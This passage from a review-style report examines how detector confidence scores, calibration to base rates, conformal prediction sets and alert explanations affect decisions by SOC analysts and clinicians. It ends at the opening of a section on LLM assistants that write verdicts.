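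| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after (× 81) | Chance that a "90%" case is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.82 to 1 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.081 to 1 | 7.5% |

In general:

new odds = displayed odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If the vendor calibrated the detector on a test set in which half the cases were threats, a score of "90%" is only nine times as likely for a threat as for a harmless case. When 1% of the cases an analyst sees are threats, a case with that score has about an 8% chance of being one.

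The correction changes which alerts are worth checking, but not their order in a queue sorted by score. Software should apply it before displaying the score, because few analysts will convert odds in their heads. The team also needs to know what base rate the vendor assumed, so it doesn't apply the correction twice. If the threats have changed, or a new scanner produces different images, the factor of 81 no longer holds and the team has to recalibrate on fresh cases.

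### Learning to read a misleading score

Perhaps analysts could learn from experience that "90%" means 45%. Li and Steyvers tested something similar with a simulated AI and 200 members of the public recruited online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, saw which colour the AI picked as more common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The two colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. After every trial, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

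| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to discount an overconfident AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to interpret. In the group that saw it, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers estimate that these people ended up treating the score as uninformative.

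They describe what participants learned with a line in log-odds:

ln(perceived odds that the AI is right) = b + w × ln(displayed odds)

Here b is a person's general readiness to believe the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. When the base rate changes, they need to make the same kind of adjustment, this time to the odds that a case is a threat. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, they need to keep w at 1 and lower b by ln(11), or about 2.4. The overconfident AI's scores were too high by only 1 on this scale.

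Learning was also much easier in the experiment than it would be in a SOC. The AI was wrong half the time, which gave participants many mistakes to learn from, and its scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that an ideal observer could have reached 97%. At a 1% base rate, a set of 50 cases would contain a real threat less than half the time, and an analyst might never hear the outcome. It would be unwise to ship an uncalibrated score and hope that analysts learn how to interpret it.

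### Whether graded alerts help

Researchers disagree about whether people make better decisions when they see how confident a detector is. Bartlett and McCarley list experiments on both sides. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) used alarms with four levels, from silence to an urgent warning, and found better performance than with a simple alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) also found a benefit, but Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) did not.

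Bartlett and McCarley's own dot experiments, described earlier, found none. Their follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), tested format directly, using a simulated aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid showed its verdict with a raw signal value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a phrase expressing confidence, or a phrase with a graphic. Participants performed similarly with all five formats, at a level predicted by some of the least efficient rules for combining two judgements.

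One reason may be that there was little to gain from a finer scale. In the earlier example comparing those rules, losing the grades lowered even an ideal analyst's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Shifting the criterion only half as far as it should go lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points, and a finer scale does not correct that habit.

Where the levels are set may matter too. Swanson's master's thesis, *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (2010), compared four simulated aids in a search for misshapen "cells". All had a d′ of 2, and half the displays contained a target. The simple aid gave a verdict every time and was right 84% of the time. The three graded aids could also answer "uncertain", and their definite verdicts were right 90%, 94% and 96% of the time. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, they would have left about 19%, 38% and 50%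 of displays undecided, respectively. A designer can thus make the top level as accurate as they like by having the aid use it less often. Every aid improved detection, but the advantage of the graded aids over the simple one was only a trend. Swanson also describes a simulated baggage-screening study by McCarley, in which people used a graded aid more readily than a simple one, and more readily still when it gave definite verdicts more often.

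Competing tasks probably also explain part of the split. In a cockpit study by Bustamante (2008) that Swanson reviews, alerts that showed likelihood led to more accurate decisions, especially when workload was high. A pilot who sees a "low" alert can decide to finish another task first, while someone judging one picture of dots at a time has no such choice. A SOC is closer to the cockpit, because its analysts can open the strongest alerts first. This is an inference from different experiments, not a result from any one of them.

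A more recent user study, *Engaging with AI* (2025), reports that showing confidence levels helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. This doesn't overturn the null results, because the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Lists with a guaranteed coverage rate

Conformal prediction turns a detector's scores into a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Cresswell and colleagues describe the standard procedure:

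1. Collect n cases with known answers that the detector did not train on.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the score that the detector gave the true answer. A large value means that the detector fitted the truth badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 cases and an error rate of 5%, that is the 950th.
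4. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the score is below that value.

Suppose the 950th value is 0.85, so any answer scoring above 0.15 goes on the list. If the detector scores the failed login at 0.62 for a misconfigured script, 0.30 for an intruder and 0.08 for a mistyped password, the analyst sees the first two. On average, at least 95% of lists will contain the right answer, even with a poor detector, though its lists will be longer. This holds only if new cases are so similar to the calibration cases that no one could tell if the two were shuffled together.

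The guarantee is less useful in detection work than it seems. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains that when there are only two possible answers, the list can contain "yes", "no", both or neither. That is much the same as a graded alert with an "uncertain" level. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so when threats are rare, a detector that always answers "harmless" can meet it while missing every threat.

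Calibrating threats and harmless cases separately solves this problem but requires many known threats. With 50 calibration cases and a target of 90%, a particular team's coverage could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%. With 1,000 cases, it would be between about 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee, which formally holds for a calibration set of any size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use calibration sets that are too small.

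In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that coverage has no clear relationship to what the person is trying to decide. An analyst who should check any alert with more than a 5% chance of being real needs to know each alert's probability, which a list reading "script or intruder" doesn't give.

### Experiments with prediction sets

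Cresswell and colleagues tested real models with 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked without help, with the model's three most likely answers, or with a conformal list that had about the same coverage. The conformal lists averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

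People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, but they were not consistently faster. The advantage in accuracy was clearest when the list held a single answer. On two of the tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than the people using the lists. On the emotion task, participants were right 59% of the time with conformal lists and 55% with fixed ones, while the model alone was right 67% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw one answer with a percentage, which is the display most designers would otherwise choose.

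In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online to label photographs from 1,000 possible categories. Participants had either no help or one of three aids from a real model: its top answer with a score, its top ten answers with scores, or a conformal list. On ordinary photographs, conformal lists did no better than the other two aids and sometimes worse. The lists did help on photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost. This is a little awkward for the theory, because such changes break the condition the conformal guarantee depends on. In the selected photographs, the lists still usually contained the right answer, but they averaged 91 categories for the hardest altered ones.

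*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports human experiments in which lists mostly improved people's accuracy, but less so for groups on which the model was weak. Adjusting the lists to give every group the same coverage made the inequality worse. A SOC that equalises coverage across types of attack may have the same problem, with long, unhelpful lists for the attacks its detector is weakest on.

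These participants were laypeople. Professional use is still mostly at the planning stage. For example, *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a study with radiologists as future work. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with labels from several experts. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Specialists may find these extra classes more irritating than laypeople would.

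### Marking the place

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied a display that guides visual search. Students wearing an augmented-reality headset looked at a picture of a toy-block object for five seconds, then searched for it among 48 objects around a room. They searched unaided or with one of three simulated cues: an arrow pointing at the object, a small map marking its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

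For 28 of the 56 students, the cue was wrong on two of the 12 trials with each type of cue. On those trials the target was missing, and the arrow and the map led to a similar object in the room instead. The correct response was to report the target absent. The instructions had warned these students that the cues might be imperfect.

| | Accuracy, cue right | Accuracy, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
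| Icon | 80% | 43% |

(One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the icon when it was wrong, which looks like the error rate.) Unaided accuracy was about 65%. The arrow was also the fastest cue, while the icon made people slower than they were with no cue.

The map was less direct than the arrow but failed almost identically, so precise cues do not seem to be more dangerous than vague ones. The arrow and map showed a location, which left students to compare the cued object with a memory, whereas the icon showed the true target's appearance and kept it available for comparison. Warden and colleagues suggest that this encouraged a more thorough check. Each person saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the exact figures are uncertain, although the gap between arrow and icon is large.

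Even so, the arrow was probably the better cue overall. At the tested reliability of 83%, the figures in the table average about 76% for the arrow and 74% for the icon. If those figures held at other reliabilities, the icon would do better only when the cue was right less than about 77% of the time. That threshold could be higher where one kind of error is much more serious than the other.

Location cues can also draw attention away from whatever they don't mark. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers were given cues that were 85% reliable, shown either as an arrow in a headset or on a hand-held display. The arrow helped them more when it was right and misled them more when it was wrong, and soldiers using it noticed fewer dangerous targets that had no cue. This is a reason for radiologists and baggage screeners to look at the image once before the marks appear,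 as the MASAI radiologists did with high-scoring examinations.

### A simulation of SOC displays

The study closest to a SOC, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026), used simulated analysts. It ran two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of network traffic, and applied three fixed rules to the scores to represent analysts using three interfaces. When the interface shows only a label, the simulated analyst escalates at a score of 0.5. When it shows uncalibrated confidence, the assumed threshold is 0.7. The proposed interface shows calibrated confidence, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on costs. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, its threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09.

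| Classifier | Simulated interface | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Bare label | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Uncalibrated confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Bare label | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Uncalibrated confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
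| Random forest | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed rule's advantage comes largely from its threshold. Escalating at 0.09 will miss fewer attacks than escalating at 0.5 or 0.7, and when the penalty for a miss is ten times that for a false alarm, the total penalty will usually be lower. The simulation changes calibration and threshold together, so we can't tell how much calibration contributes. The uncertainty label has no effect on these results because it forces escalation only of scores between 0.45 and 0.55, which the 0.09 threshold already escalates. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of escalating everything, which would miss nothing and incur a penalty of one unit per harmless record. Attacks are not rare in this benchmark, so that alternative is much stronger here than it would be in a SOC.

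Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that displayed confidence would push analysts to a threshold of 0.7, but an experiment would need to test this. Their proposed protocol has 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners each triage the same alerts under all three interfaces. Some of the wording suggests that recruitment had taken place, but the paper leaves the study to future work. For now, a SOC can use only the paper's cost formula, which is the earlier checking rule in another form.

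### What to display, and how to test it

The best display depends on the decision that the person has to make.

| Person | Decision | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 analyst with a long queue | Open the alert now, later or not at all | Two or three levels, cut where the action changes, with the recent share of real alerts beside each |
| Radiologist or Tier 2 analyst | How much weight to give the detector against other evidence | A calibrated probability, corrected for the local base rate, with that base rate beside it |
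| Analyst naming a type of malware | Which of several answers is right | A prediction set, if most lists are short |
| Screener searching a cluttered image | Where to look again | A mark that appears after the first look, with a reference picture of the suspected item |

Very little of the evidence comes from working analysts, so a team should test its choice before adopting it. The team can run the first test without analysts by grouping recent local cases by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of real threats, separately for the main types of case. Checking a 90% score to within five percentage points either way takes about 140 cases with that score. If the scores don't match the measured rates and the team can't correct them, showing a few broad levels, each with its measured rate of real threats, is safer than showing a false percentage.

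The next test is a crossover comparison of the new display with a bare alert, using the same detector for both. The cases should include some where the detector is confidently wrong, because a convincing display does the most harm there and ordinary traffic may supply too few of them. Hits, false alarms, decision times and the two reliance ratios will show whether the display helped. These results should be broken down by score, because a good display should make analysts defer more at high confidence than at low, and equal deference would mean they are ignoring the confidence grades.

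In a SOC, the share of alerts that analysts open shouldn't match the displayed percentage. If an alert is worth checking whenever its chance of being real exceeds 5%, a sensible analyst with enough time opens every alert marked "7.5%" and every alert marked "45%". It would therefore be misleading to infer analysts' beliefs about the detector from the share of alerts they open at each confidence level, as Li and Steyvers did with the share of the AI's answers that people accepted.

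## Giving reasons for an alert

Even with a well-calibrated score, an analyst can't tell which of the alerts marked 30% are real without information about the individual case. Many detectors therefore give an explanation with each verdict, which designers hope analysts will use to catch the detector's mistakes. In experiments, explanations have added little on average, probably because many contain nothing the analyst can check quickly.

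### Four explanations of one failed login

The earlier log line records a failed password for the non-existent user "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. The table uses invented details to show four ways to explain an alert that flags this line as password guessing by an intruder.

| Explanation | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Invalid user" added 30 points to the score, "admin" added 20 | Whether the detector relied on something irrelevant |
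| Counterfactual | No alert if "admin" were a valid user on this machine | Whether "admin" really is invalid there |
| Similar past cases | Of the 20 most similar alerts, 14 were intruders and 6 were misconfigured scripts | Whether those cases resemble this one, and how anyone knows what they were |
| Raw evidence | The same address tried 14 other machines within two minutes | The log entries themselves |

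Feature attribution divides the detector's score among the parts of the input. One common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. Suppose the score is 10% with neither "invalid user" nor "admin" in the input, 30% with only "invalid user", 20% with only "admin" and 60% with both. Adding "invalid user" raises the score by 20 points if "admin" is absent and by 40 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. For "admin" the two increases are 10 and 30, which average 20. The two values add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

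According to Rastogi and colleagues, SHAP and seven other methods would all highlight much the same items in this log line, chiefly the user name, the address and the words that record the failure. An analyst who has read the line already knows these. An attribution is more useful when it shows that a detector is relying on the wrong thing. If the port number topped the list, the analyst would have good reason to doubt the detector, because a computer picks that number more or less arbitrarily for each connection.

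A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the detector's verdict, which gives the analyst one fact to check. If that fact is whether the account "admin" exists, the analyst can look up the machine's accounts, and may find that a colleague deleted "admin" that morning and forgot about a script that still uses it. But many different changes could reverse a verdict, and the display has room for only one or two.

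Similar past cases are only as good as their labels. If analysts closed those 20 alerts without investigating, the list just repeats old guesses.

Raw evidence is directly relevant to whether somebody is guessing passwords, though it doesn't show how the detector reached its verdict. Rastogi and colleagues would replace the highlighted words with three statements: the address has made repeated attempts on several machines, "admin" is not a valid user on this one, and the activity matches a known password-guessing campaign reported by an outside source. The analyst can check each of the first two with one query. The third needs more care because many networks reuse the same private addresses. An outside report therefore can't identify this machine by its address, and the analyst should ask exactly what matched.

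### Checking and persuasion

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect people, and *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* describes both views. One view is that an explanation lets people trace a suggestion to particular features of the case and judge for themselves whether it is sound. The other is that a suggestion seems sound simply because it comes with a sophisticated-looking explanation, so people accept it without looking further. A busy person may also pick out whichever parts support the decision they already meant to make.

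The two accounts disagree about how convincing an explanation seems when the verdict is wrong. Suppose a detector's verdicts are right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If its explanations seem convincing for 90% of right verdicts and also for 90% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation leaves the chance that the verdict is right at 90%, and the analyst has no good reason to feel surer after reading it. If they seem convincing for 90% of right verdicts but only 30% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds by 90/30, to 27 to 1, or a 96% chance. An unconvincing one multiplies the odds by 10/70, which lowers the chance to 56%, so the analyst should investigate.

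The reliance ratios from the section on measurement can distinguish explanations that help analysts check a verdict from those that merely persuade them to accept it. An explanation that supports checking raises relative self-reliance, because analysts keep more of their right answers when the detector is wrong. If the explanation merely persuades, relative AI reliance rises but relative self-reliance falls. An experiment can show this difference only if it includes wrong verdicts. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy.

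### What a check costs

One proposal that would reconcile the two accounts is that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the case from scratch. A box drawn around a suspected knife in an X-ray image is easy to check because the screener only has to look for a blade in one spot, whereas clearing the bag from scratch means searching all of it. A coloured patch over dense breast tissue is hard to check because the radiologist has to interpret that tissue just as they would without a detector. People could therefore check explanations on one task and accept them unchecked on another.

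Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a detector's verdicts are wrong. An analyst who acts on a wrong verdict loses an hour, but a full investigation takes 10 minutes and always gives the right answer. Checking the detector's explanation catches 8 in 10 wrong verdicts and never flags a right one. Whenever an explanation fails the check, the analyst investigates in full.

| What the analyst does | Minutes of work per alert | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
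|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Makes a one-minute check | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Makes a six-minute check | 6.8 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Investigates every alert | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The one-minute check halves the total cost. The six-minute check costs less than a full investigation but more than accepting every verdict, so it isn't worth making. The proposal therefore needs a second condition, that the check must cost less than the errors it prevents. With these figures, the check has to take under four minutes.

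When checking a detector's reasons takes too much effort, an analyst may sensibly skip the check and accept the verdict. To an observer, this looks the same as being persuaded by the reasons. Making the reasons easier to check might help such an analyst more than a warning about automation bias would.

A box around a suspected knife helps the screener only when the detector raises an alert. If the detector misses a knife, it draws no box, so the screener has no explanation to check. Explanations therefore seem more useful for catching false alarms than misses.

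### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, different groups of people worked with different kinds of support, and every answer was either right or wrong. The effects below are in Hedges' g, as in the earlier meta-analysis.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
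|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with explanation, against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Verdict with explanation, against verdict alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The larger figure includes the benefit of seeing the verdict, so only the 0.09 measures what explanations add. With an effect of that size, the average person given explanations scores higher than about 54% of people who see the verdict alone, where 50% would mean no difference. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have a good chance of detecting this effect.

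Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for faults such as poorly describing how participants were assigned to groups or excluding many of them afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The 0.11 result is doubtful because Haag calls it significant but reports an interval that includes zero, but the effect in the high-risk studies is clearly larger. In the comparison with no support, effects did not grow with the risk of bias.

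The type of explanation made no significant difference either.

| Type of explanation | Effect against verdict alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag concludes that explanation type does not systematically affect performance, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. The interval for counterfactuals includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. Haag suggests that an explanation works when its form fits the task, because a poor fit creates extra mental work. This is close to the idea that the effort of checking an explanation matters, but the analysis didn't sort studies by how hard their explanations were to check.

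The gain of 0.09 also combined performance on right and wrong verdicts. When a detector is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept every verdict will raise their average score. So even if the gain were well established, it would not show that people were catching the detector's errors.

### Explanations with and without feedback

An analyst might learn from experience which explanations to distrust, but only by finding out how past alerts turned out. If alerts based mainly on "invalid user" keep being traced to misconfigured scripts, the analyst soon stops finding that reason convincing.

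Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, examined this possibility by re-analysing the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case in any condition. The table compares human-AI pairs with the better of their two members, so a negative figure means that the pair did worse.

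| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Conditions with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value under the statistical model. Among conditions with explanations, the estimated difference between having and not having feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Models that allowed for an effect of feedback fitted those results about 21 times as well as models that didn't. Among conditions without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered. This is consistent with Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, in which people got feedback on every trial but no explanations, and still did worse than their detector.

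Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. The re-analysis makes this plausible but can't establish it. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, but other differences could remain.

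The −0.31 compares the pair with its better member, not with the same pair without explanations. Pairs usually do worse than their better member, so the figure could be negative even if the explanations had no effect.

Tracking people as they learn would give more direct evidence. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, and found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. Most published studies report only an average over the whole session, which hides any such change. A SOC that shows its analysts explanations but never tells them how alerts turned out resembles the condition with the worst results, although its analysts see far more than 30 alerts.

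### Clinicians given wrong advice

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) tested explanations on professionals in mammography experiments. Ninety-two radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, each rated both breasts in 15 mammograms. They believed a real AI was helping them, but the researchers had written its suggestions, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. In the first experiment, one group saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heatmap, which colours the suspicious areas of an image, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of case attributes such as the patient's age and the shape of a mass.

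Across the two experiments, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly affect their errors. In the second experiment, everyone received both explanations. Beforehand, the researchers tried to change attitudes with a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, while a control group watched nothing. The videos made no significant difference either. With 92 people spread over seven groups, only large effects would have been easy to detect.

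The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, most often before they looked at the suggestion, so many probably used the colours to decide where to look rather than to check the suggestion. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. When they saw a wrong suggestion and still gave the right answer, they took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds overall. This fits the idea that catching an error required reading the image properly, which the heatmap did little to speed up.

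Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations could expose a detector with a systematic fault. In 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the participants also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps of the X-ray. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

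| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The recovery should have been much larger if clinicians had been checking effectively, but there is also no sign that the heatmaps made bad predictions more persuasive, which would have increased the loss. The predictions seem to have persuaded clinicians with or without a heatmap.

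One of the biased models predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and discount the prediction. A written explanation that the model predicts pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over would have been much quicker to reject. However, the researchers could have written that explanation only because they had built the bias into the model themselves.

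Neurosurgeons also gained little from highlighted images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when the display also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. The surgeons completed the conditions one after another, so practice could account for some of the gain from the predictions.

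### What security analysts want

Rastogi and colleagues studied SOCs by surveying 248 security staff and interviewing 24 analysts: nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3. All participants had at least a year's experience. The researchers recruited some of them by asking earlier participants to pass on the invitation, so the sample may favour people with many professional contacts.

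The interviewees wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack and clear next steps. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. They seldom mentioned charts of feature contributions for live work, much as the radiologists seldom opened their bar charts. They also wanted context, such as whether the user had ever opened that file at that hour, and how one alert related to others. Analysts can verify this kind of context, but they can't tell from a recommended step like "isolate the machine" whether the alert is real.

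Participants were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and were backed by evidence. The explanations could simply have persuaded them, but the preference could also be sensible. Suppose one detector is right on 95 alerts in 100 and gives no reasons, while another is right on 90 but gives explanations that let analysts catch eight of its ten errors. Analysts who check the second detector's alerts will make two mistakes, compared with five if they accept every alert from the first. The preference is reasonable only if analysts do catch those errors, and the study recorded what participants said they would accept, not what they did.

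Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. Their published scores, which they derived from interview comments, don't show the fall. In the extract they print, trust averages 4.8 out of 10 for low detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. Some interviewees complained about clutter, so there may well be a limit, but the study doesn't establish where it is. The researchers also report that in a simulated SOC, explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. They don't say how many people took part or how accurate their decisions were, so analysts could have been faster because they checked less.

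*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four explanation styles. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar first and a written reason on request.

| Style | Right answers | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
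| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

This seems to contradict Haag's finding that explanation type makes no significant difference, but each percentage rests on only 96 judgements. The study also had no condition that showed a verdict without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the styles helped. The paper doesn't give the AI's error rate. If the AI's recommendations were nearly always right, the most persuasive display would have scored best. It's also unclear whether every alert appeared with every style. If not, some styles may have had easier alerts.

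The paper measures "trust calibration" with a trust questionnaire and doesn't compare the scores with how reliable the AI was. It states that novices trusted written reasons too much but gives no separate results for students and analysts. It also calls its guidelines preliminary. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The results are a reason to try counterfactuals and layered displays, but they aren't a good enough basis for a SOC to choose a product.

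### Clear, true and useful for checking

An explanation of an alert can be clear, faithful or useful for checking, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. It is clear if the analyst understands it, faithful if it identifies what drove the detector's score, and useful for checking if it helps the analyst tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Rastogi and colleagues unintentionally provide an example in their proposal for explanations that present an attack as a story. Their log has three entries: a failed password for "admin", a successful switch by "admin" to the root account, which has full control of the machine, and an outgoing connection. In the proposed story, an intruder got in by guessing passwords repeatedly, took over the root account and may have sent data out. The story is clear and easy to believe, but the log contains only one failed guess and no successful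 login. The story also cites the entry for the Windows command shell in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, although the commands in the log come from a Unix-type system. An experienced analyst who had the log entries alongside the story could quickly spot both problems, but a reader who saw only the story would have little chance of noticing them.

The heatmaps in the mammography experiments were also clear, but they didn't show how any detector worked, because a senior radiologist drew them and there was no detector. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps pointed to the biased model's real fault, yet clinicians couldn't make use of them. Highlighting "failed password" may be clear and true, but it doesn't help the analyst check the alert if the same words appear in every failed login, harmless or not. A record showing that a colleague deleted the "admin" account this morning is very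 useful to the analyst, even if the detector never had access to the record.

People's ratings of an explanation mostly measure how clear they find it. The literature review on medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 participants, mostly chosen from outside medicine, rated counterfactual images above two kinds of highlighting for understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a survey it also describes, 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high marks for understandability and trust. Neither result shows whether these people would have noticed a wrong verdict.

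An explanation's clarity and accuracy need separate tests. A team can test clarity by asking analysts to say in their own words why the detector raised the alert. To check whether the explanation matches how the detector works, an engineer can change the feature it names and run the detector again. If "invalid user" supposedly added 30 points but replacing the user name with a valid one hardly changes the score, the explanation is probably wrong, unless another feature is compensating for the change.

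Measuring whether an explanation helps analysts check a verdict requires an experiment with analysts. A SOC could reasonably start with a display that shows the verdict, the fact it most depends on, and a link to the record that would confirm or refute that fact. The team can compare this with the verdict alone in a crossover test like the one for confidence displays, using many cases that the detector gets wrong. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of wrong verdicts that analysts overturn takes about 90 judgements of wrong verdicts under each display, or nine from each of ten analysts. The team should also count how many right verdicts analysts overturn, because analysts will also catch more errors if an explanation simply makes them doubt every verdict.

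## Using assistants that write the verdict

The detectors described so far give the analyst a score, a mark or a reason, and leave the analyst to open the records. An assistant built on a large language model (a program that generates text from the text it is given) can also choose which records to retrieve, summarise them and write a conclusion. The analyst then judges a selection of the evidence, often without knowing what the assistant left out.

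### Judging a selection of the evidence

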